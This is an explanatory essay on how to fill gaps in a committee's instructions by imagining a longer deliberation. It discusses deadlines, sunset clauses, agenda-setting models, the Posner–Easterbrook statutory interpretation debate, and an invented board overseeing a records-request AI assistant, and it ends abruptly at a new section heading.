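# Deadlines and time limits when a committee's deliberation is imagined to run longer

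## Filling a gap by imagining a longer deliberation

Committees write instructions for others to carry out. Legislatures write statutes for agencies and courts, hospital boards write rules for their staff, and organisations now write instructions in ordinary language for AI systems. No committee foresees every case, so whoever follows the instructions will eventually meet a question the instructions do not answer, which is called a *gap*. One way to fill a gap is to ask what the committee would have decided if its members had kept deliberating under their own procedures. This imagined continuation is called an *extended deliberation*.

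A committee's procedures usually include rules for stopping. A vote closes the debate, the session ends, or a statute sets a deadline. A *time rule* is any rule that ends discussion, forces a decision or ends a decision's effect, at a set time or by a set vote. Time rules complicate the thought experiment because anyone who imagines the committee talking for another month has to say what happened to the deadline that made it stop. The answer matters if deadlines affect what committees agree on as well as when they agree.

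### The board and the missing rule

In an invented case, a seven-member board oversees an AI assistant that handles requests for records. The board must adopt this year's instructions by Friday at 18:00, or last year's stay in force. It meets the deadline, but the new instructions contain no rule on whether records may go to a relative of the person they concern. The following week, a man asks the assistant for his sister's file.

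If somebody can reach the board, the assistant should probably ask. The question of how to fill the gap arises when nobody can, or when the answer would come too late. A human clerk would face the same question. However, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that legal systems constrain how people read ambiguous rules through safeguards such as appellate review, while the processes developers use to align AI systems offer no comparable protection. As a result, two readings of one rule can produce inconsistent behaviour.

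Before imagining a deliberation, the assistant could read the rest of the text more closely. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested this approach in *Generative Gap Filling* by hiding a negotiated term in real contracts and asking readers to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and practising lawyers 59% of the time. Language models given only the remaining text were right 88% of the time. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right about 60% of the time when it was idiosyncratic. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that around two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract.

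But the parties had agreed on every hidden term in that experiment. Arbel and Hoffman argue that readers can probably recover many terms nobody drafted, too, but they limit this claim to cases where the parties did not deliberately disagree. The board may have said nothing about relatives because no member thought of them. Or the question may have come up on Wednesday and split the board, and the members dropped it to get everything else through by Friday. In that case, there is no agreed answer to recover, and the assistant has to work out how the disagreement would have ended.

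Filling a gap by imagining a longer deliberation resembles methods used elsewhere. Judges who practise *imaginative reconstruction* ask what the enacting legislature would have done had it considered the question. The AI proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, described in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, involves working out what people would want if, among other things, they could consider all the arguments.

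### Why hold the committee's procedures fixed

The assistant could ignore procedure and ask only what seven sensible people would conclude about relatives. That approach would work for many questions, but it fails when the members' opinions alone don't settle the matter, and such cases are easy to construct.

Suppose the board has three options for a relative's request: refuse it, release the file with the person's written consent, or release it to any close relative. Three members rank them refuse, consent, release. Two rank them consent, release, refuse. The last two think consent forms are unworkable, and their ranking is release, refuse, consent. In pairwise votes, refusing beats consent five to two, consent beats release five to two, and release beats refusing four to three. Each option loses to one of the others, so the result depends on the order in which the chair puts them to the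 vote.

| First vote | The winner then faces | Result if members vote for what they prefer at each step | Result if members look ahead to the final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or consent | Release | Release | Consent |
| Consent or release | Refuse | Refuse | Release |
| Release or refuse | Consent | Consent | Refuse |

The same seven people can settle on any of the options without changing their opinions. The result also depends on the voting threshold. If replacing one option with another took five votes, release could no longer displace refusal, because it has only four.

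Real committees can behave like this. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with a flying club to which they belonged. The club was to meet once and choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier meetings had cut the options from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, members disagreed strongly about those, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone, though they did not claim to know exactly which circumstances. A later article in the *American Political Science Review*, *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, addresses the objection that members who look ahead will defend themselves. Earlier theory had found that strategic voting considerably reduces the power of the *agenda setter*, the only member who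 may make proposals, but that theory covered only one special type of agenda. When the analysis includes every type that common parliamentary practice allows, agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters.

"What the board would have decided" is an incomplete description until someone specifies the order of proposals and the voting rule. The obvious choice is to use the board's real procedures. Those procedures also give the board its authority, since the assistant answers to the board as a body and has no duty to obey the averaged opinions of its seven members.

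A fair objection to this is that procedures contain accidents. If release wins only because the chair called it last, an agent who reproduces the chair's ordering also reproduces her advantage, and it is hard to see why the man asking for his sister's file should care about that. An agent could imagine a fairer procedure instead and might get a better answer. But that would answer a different question, and the agent would be choosing what counts as fair.

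The objection is stronger against time rules than against voting rules. Someone may have set the deadline at 18:00 on Friday because the building closes then. Anyone who imagines the discussion running longer has also already relaxed one of the board's procedures while claiming to respect the rest.

### Kinds of time rule

*Closure by vote* lets members end a debate. In the British House of Commons, a successful closure ends the debate immediately and the House must then decide the question, according to UK Parliament's *Closure motions*. If the closure goes to a vote, it needs a majority and at least 100 members in favour. MPs mostly use it when a motion would lapse undecided if someone were still speaking when time ran out. The Speaker can decline to put the closure to the House if debate has been inadequate or if ending it would infringe the minority's rights. The US Senate's version,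 *cloture*, normally needs 60 votes and, on most questions, then allows at most 30 more hours of consideration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*.

A *session end* stops business all at once, whatever stage it has reached. UK Parliament's *Prorogation* describes how the formal close of a session, usually after about a year, ends nearly all parliamentary business. Questions that ministers have not answered stay unanswered. Until around the turn of the century, almost all pending bills fell too, and their sponsors had to reintroduce them. The UK government's *Carrying over Bills* (2024) sets out a procedure by which certain government bills can resume in the next session. An earlier edition, *Carrying over bills* (2020), adds that neither House lets an ordinary public bill survive a dissolution, when the whole parliament ends and voters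 elect a new one.

An *external deadline* is one set by someone outside the committee. The board's Friday deadline is external if the body that created the board imposed it. In American law, the usual example is a deadline that Congress sets for a federal agency. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, treat this control over timing as a basic way to control agencies, and one that scholars had largely overlooked. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* distinguishes nonbinding time frames from hard statutory deadlines. Where Congress sets neither, an agency must still act "within a reasonable time". Agencies often miss even hard deadlines, and Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, reports more than 1,400 such misses.

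A *sunset clause* applies to a decision the committee has already made. A law with such a clause lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to UK Parliament's *Sunset clause*, one is included because of a feeling that Parliament should have the chance to judge the law's merits again after a fixed period. If the board's instructions carried a twelve-month sunset, the board would have to revisit them within the year, even if nobody had noticed the gap about relatives.

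### What takes effect if nobody decides

How much pressure a deadline puts on committee members depends heavily on the *reversion outcome*, which is what follows if they miss it. For the board, that is last year's instructions. A member who finds those instructions tolerable can let Friday's deadline pass, while one who finds them dreadful may concede a lot to avoid them.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analyzed a single vote on public spending. An official who wants the largest possible budget makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If voters reject it, a "reversion rule" sets the spending, perhaps at zero or last year's level. Each voter compares the proposal with the reversion and votes for the one they prefer. Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100 and every voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally.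 If the reversion is 80, the official can get 120 approved, because 120 is no further from 100 than 80 is. If the reversion is zero, the official can get 200. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that as long as the reversion is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that voters approve, and can raise it. Once the reversion is at or above that level, the official can gain nothing by proposing more than the reversion.

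A policy change in Oregon later gave some evidence that this happens outside the model. Before 1987, the reversion in Oregon school budget votes was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" set it at the previous year's spending or higher. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to use the reversion as a threat. The evidence covers only one state and one kind of budget, but the effect is in the direction the theory predicts.

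The model has a single vote and no time limit, but a deadline can create much the same situation. If there is time at 17:55 on Friday for one more proposal but not for a counterproposal, the members have to choose between that proposal and last year's text.

### Four ways to treat Friday at 18:00

The assistant now has to decide what to do with the deadline in its thought experiment. It has four options, which differ in when the imagined members run out of time and in what happens if they haven't agreed by then.

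Keeping the time rule means that the imagined board has the same time limit as the real one. The assistant supposes that a member raised the question of relatives before 18:00 on Friday and that the board had to fit this extra topic in with everything else, without any added time.

**Lengthening** the deadline means imagining that the members have more time and know when it ends. For example, the board might have until the following Friday at 18:00, and last year's instructions would still remain in force if it adopted nothing by then.

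**Renewing** the session means imagining a series of sessions, each with its own deadline and each starting from the last one's result. The board meets again the next week with Friday's text already in place. If it cannot agree about relatives by the new deadline, Friday's text stays in place with its gap, and the board can take up the question again the week after.

Removing the time rule means imagining that the members deliberate until they settle the question, with no deadline after which last year's instructions apply by default. The assistant then has to say how it would interpret a discussion that never settles.

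The choice among these four matters mainly because a deadline can serve at least five purposes besides setting the time of the decision. One deadline can serve several of these at once, so an agent who postpones the Friday deadline for the sake of one may undermine the others.

- It can make disagreement costly, because members who hold out past 18:00 get last year's instructions.
- It can give someone the last proposal, as when only the chair may offer a text and there is time to vote on just one more.
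- It can ration attention among issues, since an hour spent on relatives is an hour lost to some other rule (deadlines for agencies, Mastrodimos notes, can reshuffle their priorities).
- It can cut learning short, if the board has to vote before it finds out how often relatives ask or what happens when they get the files.
- It can fix whose term of office counts, because a decision due this Friday belongs to the members who sit this Friday, and a longer deliberation might belong to their successors.

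## Courts that ask what a legislature would have decided

Judges regularly find gaps in statutes and have nobody to ask about them. The legislators who wrote the statute may have left office, and the current legislature can answer only by passing another law. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, thought the court should imagine what the enacting legislature would have wanted. Frank Easterbrook, who sat on the same court, thought judges had no authority to do this, partly because a legislature has limited time to make law.

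### The officer and the garbled order

Posner (1986), in *Legal Formalism, Legal Realism, and the Interpretation of Statutes and the Constitution*, compared a judge to an officer under fire. A platoon commander leading an attack finds an enemy pillbox in his way and radios his company commander to ask whether to go straight at it or pass it on the left. He hears "Go", then static, and can't get through again. Posner thinks it would be irresponsible to wait for the radio to recover. Whatever the lost words were, the company commander wanted the platoon past the pillbox, and he would rather have his subordinate pick a route than let the attack fail. A judge with an unclear statute should likewise ask what its framers would have wanted a court to do now that communication has broken down.

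A judge who asks what a legislature would have decided isn't free to do whatever he thinks best. Posner held that judges must be obedient in the way a lieutenant is, who can't replace the army's doctrine with his own. The creative part is working out what someone else would have done if he had also known what the judge knows. The imagined legislators therefore have information that the real ones lacked, and it isn't obvious how far that information should change their answer.

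Posner's example is state laws that drew jurors from the people eligible to vote. Women could not vote when the legislatures passed these laws. Once women gained the vote, a Pennsylvania court let them serve on juries, while courts in Illinois and Massachusetts kept them off. The legislators had certainly not intended women to be jurors. Posner doubts that they meant to keep women off juries indefinitely, and suspects they just wanted anyone fit to vote to be fit to serve, but he calls this argument no more than plausible.

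The officer has an easier problem than many judges do, because his company commander had already decided and only the radio failed. When a legislature never reached a question, a judge has no decision to recover. Both routes also served the commander's aim, so even the wrong one was better than doing nothing. On the board that oversees the records assistant, some members would want to refuse a relative and others would want to release the file, so a wrong guess takes something from one group and gives it to the other.

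Posner knew that many statutes are compromises between groups with selfish ends, but he argued that a document can have a single purpose even though its drafters had different motives. This seems right when the gap concerns how to achieve the purpose, but it doesn't help much when the gap concerns what the drafters disagreed about.

### Time as a limit on power

Easterbrook had attacked this way of reading statutes before he became a judge, in his 1983 article "Statutes' Domains". He proposed that courts should declare a statute inapplicable unless it expressly addresses the matter or leaves it to judge-made law. Posner quotes this proposal to criticise it. According to *Statutes' Domains and Judges' Prerogatives*, scholars widely regard Easterbrook's article as a foundation of textualism, which gives the enacted words priority over the intentions behind them.

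Easterbrook's later argument, in *Judges as Honest Agents* (2010), starts from authority. To become federal law in the United States, a bill must pass both houses in the same form during the same Congress, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. These officials serve terms of two, four or six years and then face the voters. Only what they enact through these steps during their terms counts as law. Easterbrook says a judge who reasons from what they would have done treats them as "homunculi" with perpetual tenure, who can always go back and revise their work.

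In an earlier talk, *Text, History, and Structure in Statutory Interpretation*, Easterbrook (1993) called time the scarcest political resource and said that the Constitution "uses this scarcity to limit legislative power". A court that asks how an expired Congress would have answered a new question extends that Congress's term beyond this limit. On this view, a fixed term limits legislative power as the president's veto does, since both stop some laws that a majority of legislators would have liked to pass.

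This argument would hold even if judges knew exactly what legislators wanted. Easterbrook illustrates it with a case about oil price controls. Congress repealed the federal controls, and during the debates members on both sides unanimously called for the market to take over. Puerto Rico then introduced its own controls. A federal appeals court held that Congress's preference for the market had to prevail. In 1988 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because, although nobody doubted what Congress wanted, Congress had never put that preference into a law.

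*Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2018, describes legislatures as agents of the people whose mandates are limited in time as well as scope. It uses this idea to explain why a legislature can neither protect its laws from its successors nor retroactively undo its predecessors' work. In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Eric Posner and Vermeule (2002) report that the Supreme Court treats the rule against binding a later legislature as a constitutional axiom, which their essay reappraises. A court that fills a gap on behalf of a past Congress doesn't quite break the rule, since today's Congress can overturn the result, though it would have to pass a law to do so.

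Richard Posner replied to the 1983 article that the framers of the Constitution, although they worried about legislative excess, did not make laws expire with the Congress that passed them. Easterbrook accepts this, and says in *Textualism and the Dead Hand* (1998) that laws remain in effect until they are repealed. He objects to giving a legislature more time to make laws, which is a separate question from how long its laws last. This distinction does not answer Posner's practical worry, which is that legislators work under severe time pressure and foresee little. If courts apply their statutes only to the cases they foresaw, much legislation will be obsolete within a few years.

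### What Easterbrook's objection rules out

Easterbrook's complaint about extended terms applies most clearly to lengthening or removing a time rule. A judge who imagines the enacting Congress sitting for another month after its term, or sitting until it settles the matter, gives it time the Constitution does not allow. Other judges and scholars ask what the present Congress would do, which is closer to renewing the session with some of the members replaced. Easterbrook rejects that too, because the present Congress has the authority to answer but hasn't done so, and he says an opinion poll of legislators is not law.

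This objection is harder to make against a judge who keeps the time rule. That judge supposes that somebody raised the question while the enacting Congress was still sitting, and so does not extend its term. Easterbrook can still say that Congress never enacted the imagined answer. The judge must also suppose that Congress had time for the question, which could be a large change to the facts in the last week of a session. By Easterbrook's account, legislatures enact most of their laws in their final weeks or months, so a further amendment might have displaced another measure or defeated the bill that carried it.

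Holding a legislature to what it finished in time can also mean enforcing its drafting mistakes. Congress once created a new chapter of the bankruptcy code whose text did not let people convert pending cases to it. The conference report, which explained the final version, said that they could and described in great detail when. Easterbrook wondered whether someone, in the rush at the end of that Congress, had picked up the wrong piece of paper and sent it to the president, but his court enforced the text. Hurried drafting was at issue again, with far more at stake, when the Supreme Court decided King v. Burwell (2015).

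### Laws as packages

Easterbrook argues that even a judge with the authority to imagine a vote is likely to imagine the wrong kind, because legislators rarely decide one issue at a time. If a proposal has wide support, someone will attach a contentious amendment to it to help a less popular measure pass. An anti-abortion clause was attached in this way to the bill that became the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005. The clause delayed the bill for years and almost led to its defeat, which a poll of members on bankruptcy alone would not have predicted.

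Posner makes a related point in criticising a 1970 Supreme Court decision about a longshoreman who died aboard a ship docked in Florida. A federal statute, the Death on the High Seas Act, allowed relatives to sue over deaths farther out at sea, and the Court drew on it to create a similar right in coastal waters. Posner complained that the Court had in effect deleted the word "High". He added that if courts disregard the limits written into a statute, legislators can no longer defend later bills by pointing to their limits, and colleagues who would have accepted a narrow measure may vote against it.

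How gaps are filled can affect which compromises members agree to. One board member may have accepted Friday's text only because it contained nothing about relatives. If the assistant then fills that gap the way she feared, she has reason to vote against the next text that leaves something out, and the board may find it harder to meet its deadline.

The package argument also complicates the choice between keeping and renewing. Before 18:00 on Friday, a member who wanted relatives to have access could have offered a concession on another rule in exchange. If the board meets again the following week with Friday's text in place, it has already settled those other rules and would reopen them only if somebody wanted to. The imagined bargain over relatives may therefore end differently even though no member has changed her mind.

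### Three predictions

Easterbrook's remaining criticism is that judges are bad at guessing what legislators would do. In two of the cases he discusses, the judges made fairly definite guesses, and on his reading they also did so in a third.

In **West Virginia University Hospitals v. Casey (1991)**, the hospitals had won a civil rights suit and asked the losing side to pay for their expert witnesses as well as their lawyers. The statute mentioned only attorneys' fees, though more recent statutes allowed both. The hospitals argued that Congress would have included expert fees if it had considered the issue. The Supreme Court majority held that this argument mistook the role of judges. An earlier Congress that wrote a less generous statute might have forgotten about expert fees, but it might equally have disagreed with the later one. The Court was looking for the will that Congress had fixed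 in a particular enactment, "not a will evolving from Session to Session." Justice Stevens dissented and wrote that only time would tell whether the majority had interpreted the will of Congress correctly.

Congress returned to the subject later that year. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 allowed courts to award expert fees in suits over job discrimination and over racial discrimination in contracts. It left out some other civil rights suits, including the hospitals' claim over Medicaid payments. The Act also capped damages awards and changed some earlier rulings that had favoured plaintiffs. Easterbrook maintains that its pro-worker provisions could not have passed without the pro-employer ones. A prediction that Congress would favour expert fees would have been partly right, but probably would not have captured how far Congress would go or what employers would get in the same bill.

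**Logan v. United States** concerned an oddity in a federal law that imposes longer sentences on people with earlier violent felonies. The law can count a state misdemeanour as a felony if the maximum sentence is long enough, and Logan's Wisconsin convictions for domestic battery each carried up to three years. But the law ignores a conviction if the state has since restored the offender's civil rights, such as the right to vote. Wisconsin takes these rights from felons but not from people convicted of misdemeanours. A felon could therefore regain his rights and have the conviction ignored, while someone with a lesser conviction had no lost rights to regain.

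The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, had faced the same problem in an earlier case. It thought Congress could not have considered this result, asked how a sensible legislature would have handled it, and was confident that Congress would have treated the two groups alike. Easterbrook's court disagreed in 2006. Easterbrook pointed to a neighbouring provision, which bans people with misdemeanour convictions for domestic violence from having guns. It contains the same exception for restored rights, but there Congress added that the exception applies only if the offence causes a loss of civil rights. When Congress addressed the point, it did the opposite of what the First Circuit had guessed. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision of Easterbrook's court in 2007 on the simpler ground that the statute's meaning was obvious.

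This is good evidence against the First Circuit's confidence, but weaker evidence of what Congress would have done about sentencing. The gun ban applies specifically to misdemeanours. If people who had never lost their rights counted as having had them restored, the ban would miss most of its targets in a state like Wisconsin. Congress therefore had a reason not to count them that way in the gun ban, and it lacked that reason in the sentencing law. The First Circuit had also asked about a "sensible" legislature, and Posner himself warns against assuming that legislators are reasonable people who want reasonable results.

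*Illinois Brick Co. v. Illinois* (1977) held that only direct purchasers may sue under the antitrust laws. If steel makers conspire to raise prices, car manufacturers can sue, but people who buy the cars can't. Easterbrook, who calls the case his favourite example, reads Justice Brennan's dissent as predicting that Congress was sure to allow suits by indirect purchasers. The passage he quotes is less definite. It compares the ruling to earlier decisions that had led Congress to pass the Clayton Act, an antitrust statute, in 1914. Congress had still not allowed such suits 33 years after the ruling, despite persistent proposals.

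Those 33 years cover about sixteen further two-year Congresses, each of which started with the Court's ruling in place. If Brennan was making a prediction about legislation, it had failed by 2010. But we can't infer from the inaction how a majority would have voted. Easterbrook observes elsewhere in the article that a legislature may be passive because of procedural obstacles rather than agreement with the existing rules. If the Court had ruled for indirect purchasers in 1977, the same obstacles might well have protected that ruling too.

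Easterbrook claims that judges' predictions about Congress fail "more often than not", but three cases that he chose himself can't establish a frequency. That would require collecting judges' predictions and counting how many came true. The count would be difficult because Congress has no reason to return to a subject when a court has correctly guessed what it wants, so successes leave less evidence than failures. The cases do support caution about a judge's feeling of certainty. Easterbrook suspects that a judge who is confident that Congress would enact something usually just favours it herself.

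### Justice Stevens and the cost of sending the question back

In his Casey dissent, Stevens argued that Congress is the master in statutory interpretation and can correct a court's mistakes, but that courts do the country a disservice when they ignore persuasive evidence of what Congress was trying to do. Congress must then "take the time to revisit the matter" and restate its purpose in more precise English whenever someone has left something out by accident. This objection doesn't depend on how accurately courts predict what Congress would have decided.

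Stevens and Easterbrook both start from the scarcity of legislative time. Easterbrook sees this scarcity as one way the Constitution limits the amount of law, and thinks a court defeats that limit when it supplies missing provisions. Stevens sees it as a reason for courts not to waste the legislature's time. The choice between their views depends on whether the shortage is deliberate. In *What Does Legislative History Tell Us?*, Easterbrook (1990) calls the hurdles to legislation, together with each legislature's limited time, "an essential part of the plan". If he is right, courts that follow Stevens's efficiency argument remove a safeguard. The argument would be stronger for a time limit that nobody designed as a safeguard.

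Neither judge can avoid choosing a default. If a court refuses to award expert fees, the winners of lawsuits have to seek a new statute, and if it awards the fees, the losers do. Whichever side needs Congress to act bears the burden of its crowded calendar. Easterbrook would place that burden on the side that relies on the unclear statute. That may be defensible, but it doesn't follow from a legislature's short term alone.

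### Whether the argument reaches a private board

Courts routinely fill a gap in a contract with the term the parties would have reached if bargaining had been easy. Easterbrook approves of this and calls it imaginative reconstruction in practice. Contracting parties generally share the aim of making money, and they all gain if they don't have to negotiate every detail in advance. He thinks the Constitution, by contrast, makes agreement on statutes difficult on purpose.

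He also grants that private agents need discretion. He agrees with Posner that a good secretary or sergeant avoids "empty-headed literalism", and says the same of a nanny who has to adjust a mother's instructions to do what is best for the children. Good agents know when to depart from an order to achieve more of what the principal wants. But he says these examples differ from legislation because they involve one living principal with one objective. The relationship also continues, so the agent's discretion can serve what the principal wants now. An agent who abuses that discretion can lose the job, while federal judges have tenure.

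The board with the missing rule about relatives falls somewhere between a mother and a Congress. If the same seven people sit next week, no member's term ends on Friday at 18:00, so imagining another hour of deliberation doesn't take anyone past her term. They can correct the assistant at their next meeting or replace it. The terms-of-office argument therefore has little force here, and Easterbrook's remarks about private agents support giving the assistant some discretion.

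Easterbrook's other arguments apply better to the board. Its seven members hold at least three views about relatives, so there is no single thing "the principal wants." Like Congress, the board bargains in packages. Its rules also affect outsiders, and Easterbrook stresses that people who live under rules need to know them in order to plan. The woman whose brother wants her file can read the instructions the board adopted, but she couldn't plan around a decision that the assistant only imagined the board making.

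The deadline may be part of the board's authority, depending on why it exists. If the body that created the board wanted staff and the public to have settled instructions for a year, an assistant that keeps adding rules in the board's name after Friday defeats that purpose. If the deadline is only the time the building closes, ignoring it in a thought experiment harms no one.

Easterbrook's argument regains most of its strength if the board's membership is about to change. Under the rankings described earlier, the old board's choice depends on the order of the votes. Suppose the two members who favour written consent finish their terms on Friday, and their successors favour release, as two other members already do. Release is then the first choice of four of the seven members and wins under majority rule, whatever order the chair chooses. An assistant that imagines the old board talking for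 another week includes two people whose terms have ended, and may reach a result that the actual board would reject. Because a private agent's discretion is supposed to serve what the principal wants now, the assistant should in that case imagine the new members deliberating, even though the text it is applying came from the old board.

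## A model legislature with one, three or unlimited rounds

In a mathematical model, researchers can change a legislature's time limit and hold everything else fixed, which is impossible with a real Congress. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature in which one person makes all the proposals. Adding rounds of voting while keeping a limit never hurts the proposer and often helps her. But she does no better with unlimited rounds than with a single round, and sometimes she does worse. Extending a time limit and removing it can therefore have opposite effects on the outcome.

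### The rules

The legislature has an agenda setter, who makes proposals but doesn't vote, and an odd number of voters, who decide by majority. It starts with a default policy. In each round the setter proposes a policy, the voters choose between it and the default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The winner of the last round takes effect, and the setter and voters care only about that final policy.

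The agenda setter in this model picks each proposal after seeing the previous vote and can't commit to a plan in advance. In most earlier theories of agenda control, she announced her whole sequence of proposals at the start. In the model, everyone knows everyone else's preferences and how many rounds remain. Voters look ahead, so each votes for the option that leads to the final result they prefer, even if they dislike the option itself.

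The number of rounds represents a time limit. If each round of one proposal and one vote takes ten minutes, a board that starts at 17:30 on Friday and must finish by 18:00 has time for three rounds.

The main example has four policies. The setter ranks them w, x, y, z, from best to worst, and three voters rank them as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
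| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Majorities prefer w to x, x to y, and y to both z and w. A majority also prefers z to x, and all three voters prefer z to w. Every policy loses to at least one other, as did each of the records board's three options.

### Working back from the last round

The solution to the example starts with the last round, when the setter proposes her favourite among the policies that would beat the default. If the default is z, only y beats it, so she gets y. If it is y, only x beats it, so she gets x. If it is x, both w and z beat it, and she picks w. If it is w, she leaves it alone.

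Now suppose the default is z and there are two rounds. The setter first proposes y. If y fails, z is still the default in the last round and the result is y. If y passes, it becomes the default in the last round and the result is x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they vote for y in the first round, and the legislature ends up with x.

With three rounds, the setter again begins by proposing y. If y fails, two rounds remain with z as the default, and the result is x. If y passes, two rounds remain with y as the default, and the setter then proposes x. If the voters pass x, the last round gives w, and if they reject it, the last round gives x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they would pass x. The first vote is therefore a choice between w and x, and the same two voters choose w by voting for y, even though y is voter 1's least favourite policy.

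The setter could also save time by proposing w in the first round. It would pass, because rejecting it would still lead to x.

All three voters prefer z to w, the final result. They can't keep z because Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z and would replace z with y if z reached the last round. All three voters know this, so keeping z is never one of their options.

If the legislature starts from y, the setter needs fewer rounds to get her favourite, w. With one round, the outcome is x. With two, she proposes x first and replaces it with w in the last round. The voters pass x because they prefer w to x, and rejecting it would leave y in place and make x the final outcome. A third round changes nothing, since she already has w.

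### Taking away the last round

For the version with unlimited rounds, Ali and colleagues use the rules from Anesi and Seidmann's *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (2014). Discussion ends only when the setter leaves the default alone or the voters reject her proposal. Everyone regards bargaining forever as the worst possible result. The members' strategies depend only on the current default, since there is no countdown.

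With no last round to work back from, w is an easy place to start because the setter will never want to replace it. If the default is x, she proposes w, which passes because a majority prefers it to x and voters know it will stay.

If the default is y, she can't change it. She would like x, but the voters know that once x is the default, she will replace it with w. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject both x and w. If the default is z, she can pass y because the voters know that y will stay. She can't pass w or x, since either would end in w, and all three voters prefer z to w.

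| Starting policy | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds | No last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w | y |
| z | y | x | w | y |

When the default is y, voter 2's vote accounts for the difference between one round and unlimited rounds. She votes for x, her favourite policy, if there is only one round, but against it if rounds are unlimited, because it would then lead to w, the policy she likes least.

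If the setter promised to leave x alone, the promise wouldn't be believable, because once x had passed she would want to propose w, and Voters 1 and 3 would support her. A last round leaves her no time to propose w after x passes, so it commits her to leaving x alone even if she promises nothing.

With two rounds, the same commitment becomes a threat. Voter 3 likes y best and x least. She knows that if y reaches the last round, the other two voters will replace it with x, so she helps the setter get w instead.

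A last round doesn't let the setter commit to every sequence of proposals. In a variant of the example, majorities prefer x to w and to z, and w to y. Starting from z, she gets x however many rounds there are. She could get w if she could commit to proposing w first and y second, because voters would accept w to avoid y. But if they rejected w, she would rather propose x than y in the last round, so they have no reason to believe she would propose y.

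### The general result

Ali and colleagues' Theorem 8 covers any finite set of policies that the setter and voters can rank without ties. Write U_T for how well the setter does with T rounds, and U_∞ for how well she does with no last round. Whatever the starting policy, if T′ is larger than T, then

U_T′ ≥ U_T ≥ U_∞.

Either the number of rounds never makes a difference to her, or there is at least one starting policy from which she does strictly better with two or more rounds than with one, and strictly better with one than with no limit. In the example, that starting policy is y.

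With unlimited rounds, the outcome depends on which policies the committee would leave in place. One policy *dominates* another if the setter and a majority of voters both prefer it. A *stable set* is a group of policies in which no member dominates another and every policy outside the group is dominated by at least one member. In the example, the stable set is {w, y}. Neither policy dominates the other, because the setter prefers w and a majority prefers y. Of the policies outside the set, x is dominated by w and z is dominated by y.

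With no limit, the setter gets her favourite among the stable policies that a majority prefers to the default, or keeps the default if it is stable itself. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues use this in their *Online Appendix to "Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature"* to prove that she does no better without a limit than with one round. With one round, she can choose any policy that beats the default, including unstable ones she couldn't get without a limit.

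### The records board again

The board's dispute about relatives is small enough to solve the same way. Suppose a non-voting chair makes all the proposals to the seven members, and staff refuse relatives' requests unless the board decides otherwise. The chair prefers written consent most and refusal least.

If there is time for one vote, she proposes releasing files to any close relative, which beats refusal four to three. If there is time for two votes, she can get the board to require written consent. The members pass release first because five of the seven prefer the consent rule to release and know that it comes next. If there is no last vote, the board keeps refusing. The two members who most want release vote against it because it would lead to consent forms, which they consider unworkable.

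So the same people with the same opinions choose release, consent or refusal depending only on the time limit. If the real board had time for one vote, an assistant that keeps that limit gets release, one that extends it gets consent, and one that removes it gets refusal. Any of these assistants would find it hard to claim that it was simply reporting what the board wanted.

Renewing the session is harder to classify because its effect depends on what the imagined members expect. If the board votes once a week and the members always think this week's vote is the last, they adopt release in the first week and consent in the second. If they know the meetings will continue indefinitely and care mainly about which rule they finally settle on, they will keep refusing for the same reason they would with no limit.

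This second case is close to the model in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration* (Diermeier and Fong, 2010). That model can be read as a legislature setting a policy for each period, with one proposal per period and each period's winner becoming the next period's default. Ali and colleagues doubt that legislatures usually work this way. A legislature can decide next year's policy separately from the following year's, for example by phasing in a change. It can also consider several proposals about each year before that year begins. Each year's policy then has its own deadline, even if the legislature goes on forever.

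Their argument applies to the board if each set of instructions covers one year. Its implications for the man who wants his sister's file are less clear, because the assistant has to answer him at some point. If the imagined members know when, they have a last round.

### When more time makes no difference

Given enough rounds, the setter can always get her favourite policy if and only if the problem is *manipulable*, meaning that for every other policy, there is one that she and a majority both prefer to it. With finitely many policies and no ties, she needs at most one round fewer than the number of policies, which is three in the example.

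Many simple disputes aren't manipulable. When everyone disagrees along a single line, such as how much to spend, extra rounds can't help the setter. In the school budget example with a reversion of 80, the official could get 120 approved. Even unlimited rounds wouldn't help the official, because once 120 is the default, a majority will reject anything higher and the official won't propose anything lower.

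The situation changes when policy covers several issues. Suppose each member has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Ali and colleagues show that with three or more issues, the problem is almost always manipulable. With two issues it may not be, and it never is when the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. The setter can therefore gain by adding a third issue to the debate, even if the current policy on that issue already suits her.

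This result holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something very different. It may be less alarming than it looks, because the theorem guarantees only that some number of rounds is enough. That number might be very large if each round moves the policy only a little, and a board with half an hour left may not have time for nearly that many.

### Dividing money

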